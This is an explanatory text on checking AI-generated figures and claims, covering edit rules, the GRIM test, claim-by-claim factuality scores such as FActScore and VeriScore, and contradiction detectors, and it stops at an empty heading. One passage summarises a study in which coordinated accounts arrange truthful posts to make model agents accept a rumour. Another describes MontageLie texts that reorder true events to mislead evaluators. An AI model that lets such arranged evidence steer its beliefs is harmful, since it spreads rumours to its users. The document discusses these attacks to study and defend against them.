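Of the two rules, the record breaks only the first, which involves the years of birth and marriage. Changing the year of marriage would not fix it, because a woman born in 1962 could not have married before 1977, and this one was a widow by 1970. The two rules together imply a third, that nobody is widowed before 15, and the record breaks that one as well. The year of birth is the only field in both broken rules. Changing it to 1942, which differs by one digit, fixes the record.

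Fellegi and Holt proved that once the list of rules includes all the implied ones, a record can be repaired by changing any set of fields that includes at least one from each broken rule. The smallest such set is a smallest hitting set, but it is only sure to be enough when the list of conflicts is complete. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* illustrates this with a questionnaire about housing support. A household says it received an allowance and gives an amount larger than its total housing costs. Changing "yes" to "no" means the two amounts are no longer compared, but a household without an allowance has to leave the amount blank, so that field must change as well.

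Finding the fewest fields to change can take a long time when there are many rules, but checking a proposed correction is quick. The framework adds up a penalty for every broken rule, and the total is zero only if the record satisfies all of them. A program can therefore independently test a correction from any source, including a language model. A correction with a zero total may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

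Changing as few fields as possible makes sense when errors are rare and unrelated, as with slips of the pen, but a model's errors may be related because it can calculate several figures from one bad guess. Statistical offices also fill in the changed fields, often with values from similar records that satisfy the rules. In generated text, this would replace a visible conflict with another invented figure.

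### Means that whole numbers cannot produce

Some figures are impossible because of how people collected the data. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the mean must be a whole number divided by 28. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this into a check for published research. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

In one example, the reported mean of 28 whole-number answers is 5.19. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the total should be 145 or 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean that rounds to 5.19.

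For means with two decimal places and fewer than 100 people, the number of impossible endings is generally 100 minus the number of people. With 28 people, 72 of the 100 endings are impossible, so a language model that made up the last two digits without regard to the sample size would fail the test about 72% of the time.

The same test works for percentages reported to one decimal place in samples of up to 1,000. Brown and Heathers ask readers to show that 29.1% of 847 people is impossible. The nearest whole numbers, 246 and 247, give 29.0% and 29.2%.

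Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles, 71 of which had suitable data. Of those 71, 36 had at least one mean that appeared to be impossible, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. The nine may not be typical, since people with something to hide are less likely to share their data.

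GRIM catches fewer errors as samples grow. With 75 people, a mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing, though six mistyped means in one article have only an 18% chance of all passing. With 100 people or more, practically every two-decimal mean passes.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects cases in which the test misled people. In a debate over studies of whether men can smell sexual arousal, a critic treated each participant's score as one whole number, and several means looked impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which makes more means possible. In the example above, if each of the 28 people had answered three questions, there would be 84 answers, and 436/84 rounds to 5.19.

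A missing final zero can change the result of the check. If 16 people give whole-number answers, their mean can be 3.4 when rounded to one decimal place, but it can't be 3.40 when rounded to two. Correct mean ages can also fail the check, because some studies record ages in fractions of a year.

### Rules that models write

Experts usually write edit rules by hand, and they overlook some. Several recent systems ask language models to write them instead.

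In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) give a model a description of a table, a summary of each column and 100 sample rows. The model proposes equations, inequalities and rules about which categories can occur together, in a form that a program can run. The program tests each proposal on the whole table and keeps it if no more than 0.5% of the applicable rows break it. Otherwise, the program sends the model up to 20 rows that break the rule, and the model can revise the rule up to three times.

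They compared this with a single prompt, using tables for which they had lists of 12 equations, 17 inequalities and 13 category rules. The test was whether the models' rules could tell valid rows from rows that broke a listed rule. Precision here is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of violations caught:

| Rules | Model | Single prompt, precision | Single prompt, recall | With testing, precision | With testing, recall |
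|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.950 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equations | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.933 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Inequalities | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.741 | 0.684 | 0.911 | 0.833 |
| Inequalities | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.919 |
| Categories | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Categories | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.963 | 0.963 |

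The low scores for categories probably reflect missing rules more than bad ones. The single prompt's accuracy on categories was 0.721, which is what it would get if it judged 44.2% of the test perfectly and accepted every row in the rest, where half the rows were valid (0.442 + 0.558/2 = 0.721). Testing and three rounds of proposals helped the models find the missing rules.

Zhao and colleagues then applied the discovered rules to synthetic records from four generators, none of them language models. In the five datasets with equations, at least 98% of the records broke an equation. A repair program eliminated violations of every kind of rule, and models trained on the repaired records usually predicted real data about as well as models trained on the unrepaired ones, or better. The order of repairs mattered, since enforcing the inequalities before the equations on basketball statistics left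 some inequalities broken in 24 of 36 tests. The program also repaired only violations of rules that the system had found and could apply, so the absence of violations doesn't show that the records are realistic.

Writing a rule from one bad record is harder. Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026), in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, showed three downloadable models faulty records and had them write rules for a standard data-checking tool. A program discarded rules that did not run or did not catch the error that prompted them. On average, 93% of Gemma-4's rules ran, compared with 91% of Qwen3-Coder's and 61% of GLM-4.7-Flash's.

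A rule that runs can still be wrong. Averaged over all the models and datasets, the rules had an F1 of 0.66 at finding the error in the original record, but only 0.40 for contradictions between columns, such as a postal code that doesn't match the city. These contradictions are the errors most like the ones this reference covers. The overall F1 rose by 0.33 when the model was told which column was wrong and what kind of error it contained, so much of the difficulty was in spotting the error.

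The final rules also involved a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. On tax records, accepting six false alarms raised the share of faulty records found by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. On flight records, relaxing the rules increased the number of faulty records found by only 9% and caused many more false alarms.

Older error detectors still sometimes beat rules written by a language model. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) compares several earlier detectors, on ten datasets, with rules that a model wrote and turned into code. The model's rules scored highest on eight datasets, but an earlier detector called ED2 did better on hospital records (0.99 against 0.86) and on water quality, where both did badly (0.21 against 0.17).

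### False alarms

A rule can fit almost all records and still be wrong about the exceptions. The UN Statistics Division warns that it may be incorrect to assume that nobody below a country's minimum marriage age is married, because a census also counts people who married abroad, where the limit may be lower. A test like the one Zhao and colleagues use would keep a rule based on this assumption if at most 0.5% of the records broke it, and the rule would then flag correct records as errors. A model might also write a rule that each postal code belongs to one city, but Glock and colleagues point out that the Austrian code 4232 covers nine municipalities.

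Definitions cause false alarms even when the rule is correct. In Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, three official counts of South Korea's population aged 19 and over, taken a day apart in 2024, differ by up to 1.9 million:

| Count | People aged 19 and over |
|---|---|
| Resident register, 31 October | 43,886,398 |
| Census, Korean nationals, 1 November | 42,633,187 |
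| Census, everyone, 1 November | 44,560,450 |

The register includes Koreans living abroad but leaves out foreign residents. The first census figure leaves out both groups, and the second adds the 1,927,263 foreign residents. A checker that recorded these definitions could confirm that nationals plus foreign residents equal the total exactly, instead of reporting that the two census figures conflict.

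The choice of definition also affected how accurate a synthetic population looked. Song and Hong compared the same million invented Korean adults with two sets of official statistics, by sex, age group and province. The largest error in the share of any combination of these groups was 1.81 percentage points against the April 2026 register and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of nationals.

Models can also misapply a correct rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) combines GPT-4.1 with a solver to check whether answers follow their instructions. The system rejected 18 good answers. In 12 cases, GPT-4.1 misjudged a requirement about meaning, which it assessed without the solver. In one case, the system added a requirement that was not in the instructions. A newer model could make the same kinds of mistakes.

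Figures may also fail an equation because the source document is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of an invoice, whose total should roughly equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. If the printed invoice doesn't add up, even correctly copied figures will fail the check. A checker should therefore consult the source before attributing the error to the model.

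### Wrong figures that satisfy every rule

The ranges that prevent false alarms also let errors through. Take the late-marriage population from earlier, in which 54% of girls survive and the net reproduction rate is 0.99. Suppose a checker allows 2 percentage points either way for marriage, one year for age, half a year for spacing and 5 points for survival. It would then accept any survival figure from 36% to 77% as consistent with a level population. Those figures correspond to life expectancies from under 25 to over 50.

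An error can also spread through a page without breaking any equation. If a model starts with the wrong revenue and calculates profit, tax and cash from it, all the figures will match. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find mistakes in financial statements, instead contains 1,942 planted errors that each change a single line, so the altered figure may no longer match the totals that depend on it. Odd decimals can also make planted errors too easy to find, so *FinVerBench* treats results on rounded statements as the more conservative measure.

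Many historical facts have few equations to constrain them. *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder, 2026) describes a project that used language models to gather data on assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings in 571 polities, from the 31st century BCE to the 21st century CE, and the work people had to do to check the output. An edit rule could reject a civil war dated before the polity existed. If the model moved a real war by 30 years, or invented one in a plausible decade, the record would usually satisfy every rule, and someone would have to look it up.

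## Scoring long answers one claim at a time

Internal checks can't find a wrong figure that is consistent with all the others, so researchers who test long answers usually check the claims against a reference source. They split each answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately, then search the source for evidence on each one and label it supported or unsupported. Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported.

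Many sentences are only partly right, so claims are scored separately, even though labelling whole sentences would be simpler. For example, "Eastmere has 10,000 households, and 55% of them own their home" contains a correct figure and a wrong one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) split biographies by ChatGPT into individual facts and found an average of 4.4 per sentence. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

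### FActScore and F1 at K

FActScore made this method standard. For one answer, the formula is:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is its average precision over all the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. Precision was lower for little-known people and for claims near the end of a biography. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, in which one model splits the text into claims and another labels each claim "True" or "False" using Wikipedia passages.

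A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 method, therefore also rewards answers for containing enough supported claims. It uses Google instead of Wikipedia: a model writes five search queries for each claim, reads the snippets that come back and decides whether they support it. *VERISCORE* (2024), which adopted SAFE's score, gives the formulas. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones:

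precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. Two invented answers about Eastmere show how much depends on it:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 5 | 24 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 6 |
| Factual precision | 100% | 80% |
| F1 at K = 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
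| F1 at K = 20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The short answer scores higher if K is 5 and much lower if K is 20. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts a user wants, which varies between users. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested, so adding a model that writes longer answers can lower the other models' scores. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, which is easier to interpret.

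### Methods and scores in 2026

The 2023 and 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the methods, with newer models as checkers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists FActScore and the two halves of LongFact, the prompt set released with SAFE, among its benchmarks for 84 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker.

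Models have become very good at the older tests. Two charts from OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give these error rates for the reasoning version of GPT-5, a 2025 model:

| Test | Without web access | With web access |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

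OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that the same model got 4.5% of claims wrong on real ChatGPT traffic, and that 4.8% of its responses contained a major incorrect claim. With 7.2 correct claims per response, that error rate means about 0.34 wrong claims per response. If these were spread at random, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Most of the wrong claims must therefore have been minor, or concentrated in a few responses.

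Results for later models are harder to compare. The news site Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of responses. For GPT-5's reasoning version, it reports 1.1% and 7.3%, but OpenAI's earlier chart has 4.5% and 4.8%. Aigazine's share of wrong claims is much lower and its share of responses with a major error is higher, so the prompts or the grading probably changed between the two tests.

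Hallucination rates are much higher on harder questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding, and then on follow-up questions in the same conversation. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not contain what the model attributed to it. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best combination tested, hallucinated about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search. Newer models may do better.

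These rates are much higher than 1% partly because the questions covered obscure topics, and partly because the standard was stricter, since a claim can be true even if the cited paper doesn't contain it.

SAFE reads only search snippets, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote, or accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues' judge opens the full text of sources, including PDFs, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit of five searches. On whether a source contained the claimed content, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 92.5% between two humans. The comparison used only about 120 claims, so the judge's lead over SAFE amounts to about seven claims.

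### Five impossible claims, five out of five

None of these methods checks whether the supported claims could all be true together. The five claims about the population that stayed level for two centuries can't all be true, but a search might support each one. An article on South Asia could confirm that nearly all women married, and that they did so at 18. A study of societies without birth control could confirm the three-year birth intervals, a history of nineteenth-century Sweden could confirm the 70% survival, and a history of pre-industrial Britain could confirm the constant population. Factual precision would then be 100%, and F1 at 5 would be 1, the maximum.

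At least one of the five must be false, so the true share can't exceed 4/5. For a text with n claims whose smallest hitting set has h members:

highest possible share of true claims = 1 − h/n

If a page has 30 claims and its smallest hitting set contains three, at least three claims are false, so at most 90% can be true. An evaluator that reports a factual precision of 95% for that page must have accepted at least one false claim.

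This could not happen against one complete and consistent reference:

1. A consistent reference describes at least one possible situation.
2. The reference supports a claim only if the claim is true in every situation that the reference could describe.
3. If it supports all five claims, they are all true in that possible situation.
4. The five claims are therefore not jointly impossible.

A consistent reference is enough to rule out the false five out of five. But if the reference is incomplete, true claims can count as unsupported, which makes the score too low.

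Min and colleagues explicitly assume that the information in FActScore's source does not conflict, and they chose Wikipedia partly because it is "reasonably self-consistent". Even so, when they examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, one came from an article that credited a film with a single award for its producer in one place and with several in another. They warn against using the method with sources that often conflict.

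Web search makes this premise much harder to satisfy. SAFE in effect builds a new reference for each claim, and it never compares the passages supporting the age at marriage with those supporting the constant population.

An evaluator that breaks step 2 can make mistakes even with a perfectly consistent encyclopedia. The encyclopedia can truthfully say that women married at 18 in one country and that the population was constant in another. If the evaluator shortens the claims to "women married at 18" and "the population stayed level", it will find support for both. Real evaluations can therefore fail because their sources conflict, or because the evidence covers a different population, place or period from the claim.

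### Two people called Ann Jansson

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, give an example where the source is consistent and the split still hides the error. The source says that Ann Jansson is a Swedish former footballer, and that another Ann Jansson, a racewalker, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A model combines the two into a footballer who won the medal. The split produces two claims:

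- Ann Jansson is a Swedish former footballer.
- Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships.

The source supports both claims, so the factual precision is 100%, even though the original sentence is false. The claims would need to be specific about which Ann Jansson is meant, just as a marriage rate needs a stated population.

Eliav and colleagues told models to check whether combining the claims created a contradiction. In the reasoning that the researchers examined by hand, the models did this check but never found such a contradiction. The sample was small, so it may have contained few or none.

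*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) found that four open models tended to mix up people or things with the same name. Its corrected score, D-FActScore, accounts for who or what each claim is about and came out more than 10% lower than FActScore.

Eliav and colleagues also tested whether splitting a claim into parts helps a model decide if a source supports it. Average accuracy across eight models and three datasets was 74.1% without instructions and 73.3% when the models had to split the claim first. Accuracy rose to 76.4% when they also had to find the relevant passage for each part and distinguish contradicted claims from those with no evidence either way. Finding evidence seems to help more than splitting does. The models included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current.

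### How small should a claim be?

Longer claims keep more context, but a small mistake can then make a mostly correct claim count as wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a two-sentence text about France. The first sentence places the country in Europe, and the second gives its 2026 population as 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. A splitter that produces the smallest possible claims may output "France has a population of 64.5 million" with no date or territory. VeriScore keeps the second sentence whole, so if only the year is wrong, the entire claim fails and the text scores 1/2.

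TriQua stores a core claim and attaches the date and territory to it as qualifiers. The checker receives the claim and its qualifiers together but scores each one separately. The France text has two core claims and two qualifiers, so if only the year is wrong, the score is 3/4.

On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, the average gap between each method's scores and the human scores varied depending on which model did the checking. It was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points for TriQua, 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore, and 8.5 to 10.1 for RefChecker, which uses very short claims. The human scores also counted small facts, which probably favours a method that does the same.

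Partial credit helps locate a mistake, but it can score a wrong statistic too highly. Suppose a model writes that the US marriage rate in 2023 was 6.1 per 1,000 unmarried women. The number and the year are right for the crude rate, so TriQua might give the claim 2/3. But the denominator is wrong, and the actual rate per 1,000 unmarried women is about five times as high.

It may be better to check short claims whole than to split them. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied the evidence and asked for a verdict on a short claim, checking it whole gave an F1 of 86.2 with one model and 87.6 with another. TriQua, which splits the claim, scored 85.9 and 83.5. TriQua was more likely to reject claims that the dataset marked as supported, because it rejects the whole claim if it rejects any part.

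*DnDScore* (2024) instead gives the checker both the small claim and a version with its context restored. Adding the context changes which claims pass, so the original scores depended partly on what the split had removed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no published criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

### Bad splits and wrong labels

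A splitter can also change what the text says. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that contains a false statement. If the splitter replaces that statement with his correct date of birth, the checker will find support for a claim the biography never made.

Repetition can raise the score too. A text with one true claim and one false claim has a factual precision of 50%. If the splitter lists the true claim four times in different words, the score becomes 4/5, or 80%.

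DecMetrics therefore scores the split itself on three things:

- Completeness: do the claims together cover everything in the original text?
- Correctness: does the original text support each claim?
- Semantic entropy: do the claims have different meanings, or do they repeat one another?

The entropy formula is the same one used to compare repeated answers, but here a high value is good. A text that hasn't been split into claims scores well on the first two measures and zero on the third. Huang's trained checker was right on 99% of its own test set, which was built from Wikipedia summaries in the same way as its training data. It was right on only 83% and 72% of two standard natural language inference tests, so it may work less well on other kinds of text.

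Shorter claims aren't always easier to label either. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) had four small models label whole sentences, then split the sentences and combined the labels of the parts. Splitting lowered accuracy by 0.61 to 0.79 percentage points overall, but 89% of the sentences contained only one fact. If those sentences contributed nothing to the difference, accuracy on the rest fell by about 6 to 7 points.

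Some labelling errors cancel out in the overall score. Let p be the true share of supported claims, a the share of supported claims that the checker wrongly rejects, and b the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts:

measured precision = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If p is 98%, a is 1% and b is 50%, the measured precision is 97% + 1% = 98%. The score is correct to the nearest percentage point, even though the checker missed half of the false claims. Min and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023. ChatGPT labelled individual claims better than a LLaMA-based checker, but it accepted too many false ones, so the LLaMA-based checker came closer to the human scores for two of the three systems.

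This matters more now that reported error rates are around 1%. At that rate, the checker rejected few claims, so it can't have rejected many true ones, but it may have accepted false ones. If it accepts half of all false claims, an actual error rate of 2% will look like 1%.

Different checkers can give the same text very different scores. The original automatic versions of FActScore gave GPT-4's biographies 73.1% and 59.9%, while *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), an open version, gave them 50.1%. Across ten models, though, its scores correlated with those of both originals at over 0.99. The method is therefore better for ranking models with one checker than for measuring what share of a text is true.

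### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made up of misleading texts that contain only true events. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A text that puts Amy's outing with John first makes it look like the cause of Mike's violence.

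They made 1,303 sets of such texts from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new text presenting them in the shuffled order. They then tested whether an evaluator would score the original summary higher than the misleading one.

FActScore had an AUROC of 50.45 out of 100, where 50 is guessing. It gave high scores to nearly all the texts, whether they were true or misleading. GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 64.23 when it compared each text with the source as a whole. A current model would presumably do better at that comparison, but a claim-by-claim score can't improve much if splitting the text into claims removes the order of events.

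Zheng and colleagues also proposed DoveScore, which checks the order:

DoveScore = share of claims about events × event precision × order score + share of other claims × their precision

The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but half of the event pairs are in the wrong order. Its factual precision is 100%, but its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. On MontageLie, DoveScore's AUROC was 65.25, only slightly higher than the AUROC for reading the whole text. DoveScore would also give the five demographic claims a perfect score, because they have no order to check.

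*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies the same trick in social media feeds, where coordinated accounts arrange truthful fragments so that a model accepts a rumour. Its monitor requires a single accurate post that makes the conclusion necessarily true. This rule is strict, because some sound conclusions depend on several facts. For example, the growth rate of the invented country follows only from four figures together.

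Some misleading texts are even harder to catch because, as *SoK* points out, a claim can be logically sound and still mislead readers who infer more than it says. The survey considers this less of a problem for arithmetic. It reports that VeriFin, which uses a solver to check financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted 6 to 92.

### Why evaluators still split texts

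Scoring each claim separately catches errors that checks for internal consistency cannot. A judge that finds Eastmere's census through a search will reject a split of 55% owning and 45% renting, however consistently a model repeats it. This method also catches invented details about real sources. In one answer that Fan and colleagues examined, a model correctly cited a paper on a set of factual questions but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time, and the judge could learn this only by reading it.

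A biography with a single wrong date and another that is almost entirely invented would both fail if judged as a whole, whereas FActScore might give them 95% and 10%. The labels also show where the errors are, so an editor can correct the date and keep the rest.

FActScore counts every claim equally, so its percentage can hide how much an error matters. If the five impossible claims appear on a page with 45 trivial true ones, and the checker catches only one false claim, the page still scores 98%. OpenAI's separate count of responses with a major error is therefore a sensible addition.

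Evaluators could also close much of the gap without giving up the method. They already collect evidence for each claim, so they could record the population, place, period and definition each passage refers to, and stop counting passages about the wrong population as support. They could then use a solver or a search for minimal conflicting sets to test the remaining claims together. For the five demographic claims, the records alone would show that the survival figure came from nineteenth-century Sweden and the age at marriage from South Asia.

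## Measuring contradictions across a long text

Before evaluators add a search for conflicts to their tests, they need to know how well the search works. They can measure four things:

- whether a text contains any contradiction
- how many contradictions it contains per thousand words
- whether a detector points to the right sentences
- how many of the detector's alarms are false

A detector can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose a page divides Eastmere's residents into age groups of 40%, 50% and 20%, which add up to 110%. The page also says that 62% of households own their home and 58% of residents live in owner-occupied homes. Those two figures can both be true, because one counts households and the other counts residents. If a model flags only the housing figures, it correctly classifies the page as inconsistent, but it misses the real contradiction and raises a false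 alarm.

Researchers must also decide what counts as one contradiction. If a page puts home ownership at 62%, 55% and 70%, they could count three conflicting pairs, two figures that must be false, or one muddled topic. *TVIR* (2026), a test of research reports written by models, uses a judge model to count "distinct" contradictions. The judge's instructions exclude citation problems, as well as false statements that don't contradict anything else in the report.

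### Rare errors and false alarms

Most claims on most pages don't conflict with anything, so even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the correct ones. Suppose a collection of pages about towns contains 10,000 claims, and 100 of them conflict with another claim. A detector flags 90% of those 100, and only 5% of the rest:

- correct alarms: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 90/585, or 15%. With b for the share of claims that conflict, r for recall and f for the share of consistent claims that the detector flags:

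precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

On a test where half the claims conflict, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. To reach even 50% precision on the town pages, it would have to flag at most 0.9% of the consistent claims. AUROC doesn't depend on b, so a good AUROC on a balanced test doesn't guarantee useful alarms on ordinary pages.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for evidence against a claim. When run on 700 facts drawn at random from the English edition, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those were inconsistent with something else in Wikipedia. The other 21 were false alarms, which made up almost half of the flags but only about 3% of the 677 facts not confirmed as inconsistent.

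The 23 confirmed cases give an estimated share of inconsistent facts of 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. This is a minimum, because CLAIRE may have missed some. The paper also gives rates for five subject categories, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. All five are above the overall 3.3%, so either the other categories have much lower rates or the category rates use a different denominator.

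False alarms were a much bigger problem for Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, which looked for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. They split the document into 405 rules and sorted these into 32 groups of related rules. They then gave each group to Claude Opus 5 and asked directly for inconsistencies. It reported 221 candidates in total, of which two reviewers confirmed only 3, a precision of 1.4%. In most of the other cases, an exception, a worked example or some other part of the document resolved the apparent conflict.

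Their method, VeriSpec, uses the same model and the same groups but requires evidence for every report. The model has to describe a specific situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. This reduced the candidates to 13, of which reviewers confirmed 5, a precision of 38.5%. Reviewers read on average 2.6 reports for each confirmed inconsistency, compared with 74 for the direct question.

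In one confirmed case, one rule is that the model should not change parts of a user's text without being asked, and another is that code should normally run. The model can't follow both rules if a user asks it to add comments to a program that contains a syntax error and wants only the code back.

VeriSpec's verified search cost $11.12 in computing per confirmed inconsistency, and the direct question cost $15.82. Putting the whole document in one prompt was cheaper, but none of its 16 candidates was confirmed. The counts are small, and recall is unknown because nobody knows how many inconsistencies the document contains. But VeriSpec found more confirmed cases than the direct question did, so requiring evidence did more than make the model cautious.

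A statistics checker could similarly require the model to list the conflicting figures, show that they describe the same population and date, and write out the calculation for code to run.

### Finding the right sentences

A reader who learns only that a 30-page report is inconsistent still has to find the problem. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, use three measures of how well a model finds it:

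- Evidence hit is 1 if the model returns every inconsistent sentence, and 0 otherwise.
- Evidence precision is the share of the returned sentences that are inconsistent.
- Evidence recall is the share of the inconsistent sentences that the model returns.

Suppose the page with the impossible age groups has 30 sentences, and each age group is in a separate sentence. Three possible answers would score as follows:

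| Sentences returned | Hit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% and the 50% | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| All three age groups and two others | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| The whole page | 1 | 10% | 100% |

Evidence hit comes from earlier work. Tan and colleagues added the other two metrics because a model can get a perfect hit score by returning everything. A model can also get 100% precision by returning one inconsistent sentence and leaving out the rest.

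Researchers can average each measure over all the inconsistent texts, or only over those that the model recognised as inconsistent. The two averages have a simple relationship:

average over all inconsistent texts = share recognised × average over recognised texts

If a model recognises 80% of the inconsistent texts and has an evidence recall of 75% on those, its overall evidence recall is 60%.

Scores depend as much on which sentences are labelled inconsistent as on the formulas. Tan and colleagues used ContraDoc, an older benchmark with one labelled sentence in each inconsistent document. A contradiction usually takes two sentences, so a model that returned both would have a precision of only 50%. If it returned only the unlabelled one, it would score 0 on every metric. They also built a version with two labelled sentences per document, because hit and recall are always the same when there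 is only one label.

They then tested a method called redact-and-retry. The model lists the inconsistent sentences it finds, a program deletes them, and the model reads the remaining text. This repeats until the model finds no more. In response to a final request, the model removes doubtful sentences from the list. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, the method located inconsistent sentences better than three other prompting methods, but it was no better at deciding whether a document contained an inconsistency.

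Redact-and-retry could miss two of the three conflicting age-group figures. If the model returned only the 40%, the program would delete it, and the search would end because the remaining 50% and 20% are compatible.

### Errors that researchers planted

When researchers plant the errors in a text, they know which ones a detector should find. ContraDoc has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without, averaging about 38 sentences each. It is now mainly of historical interest, though *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses it to test whether a model can tell if a document contradicts itself, with a yes-or-no answer.

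A newer benchmark is closer to professional work. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, introduce FinED-Bench, which has 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors of 15 kinds. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and five financial experts removed unsuitable ones. Three of the kinds concern conflicting dates, numbers and calculations:

| Kind of error | Example | Best F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
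|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time contradiction | Bids due on 23 May, opened on 22 May | 57 | 39% | 80% |
| Numerical inconsistency | A tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another | 20 | 9% | 60% |
| Calculation error | A total that doesn't match its parts | 19 | 6% | 22% |

GPT-4o had the highest overall F1 on the main set, at 48 out of 100. Two finance students averaged 64 on a sample of 100 documents. On a separate English set of 56 documents, GPT-5 scored 53. These models are old, and current ones may do much better.

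The scoring is also strict, because a model has to quote the sentence containing the error and name the right kind of error. It gets no credit for finding a wrong total if it mislabels the error as a numerical inconsistency.

Splitting the documents into chunks raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's recall from 40% to 54% but cut its precision from 46% to 19%, as the formula for precision would suggest. The model checks each chunk in a separate request, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm, and it can't use text elsewhere in the document that might explain an odd figure.

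He and colleagues also report 187 errors in 50 real financial documents, or 3.7 per document, close to the 4.2 they planted. Most contradictions require reasoning across a document, but only 17.8% of the real errors did. That is about 33 errors in 236,000 words, or 0.14 per thousand words.

### Errors that people made by accident

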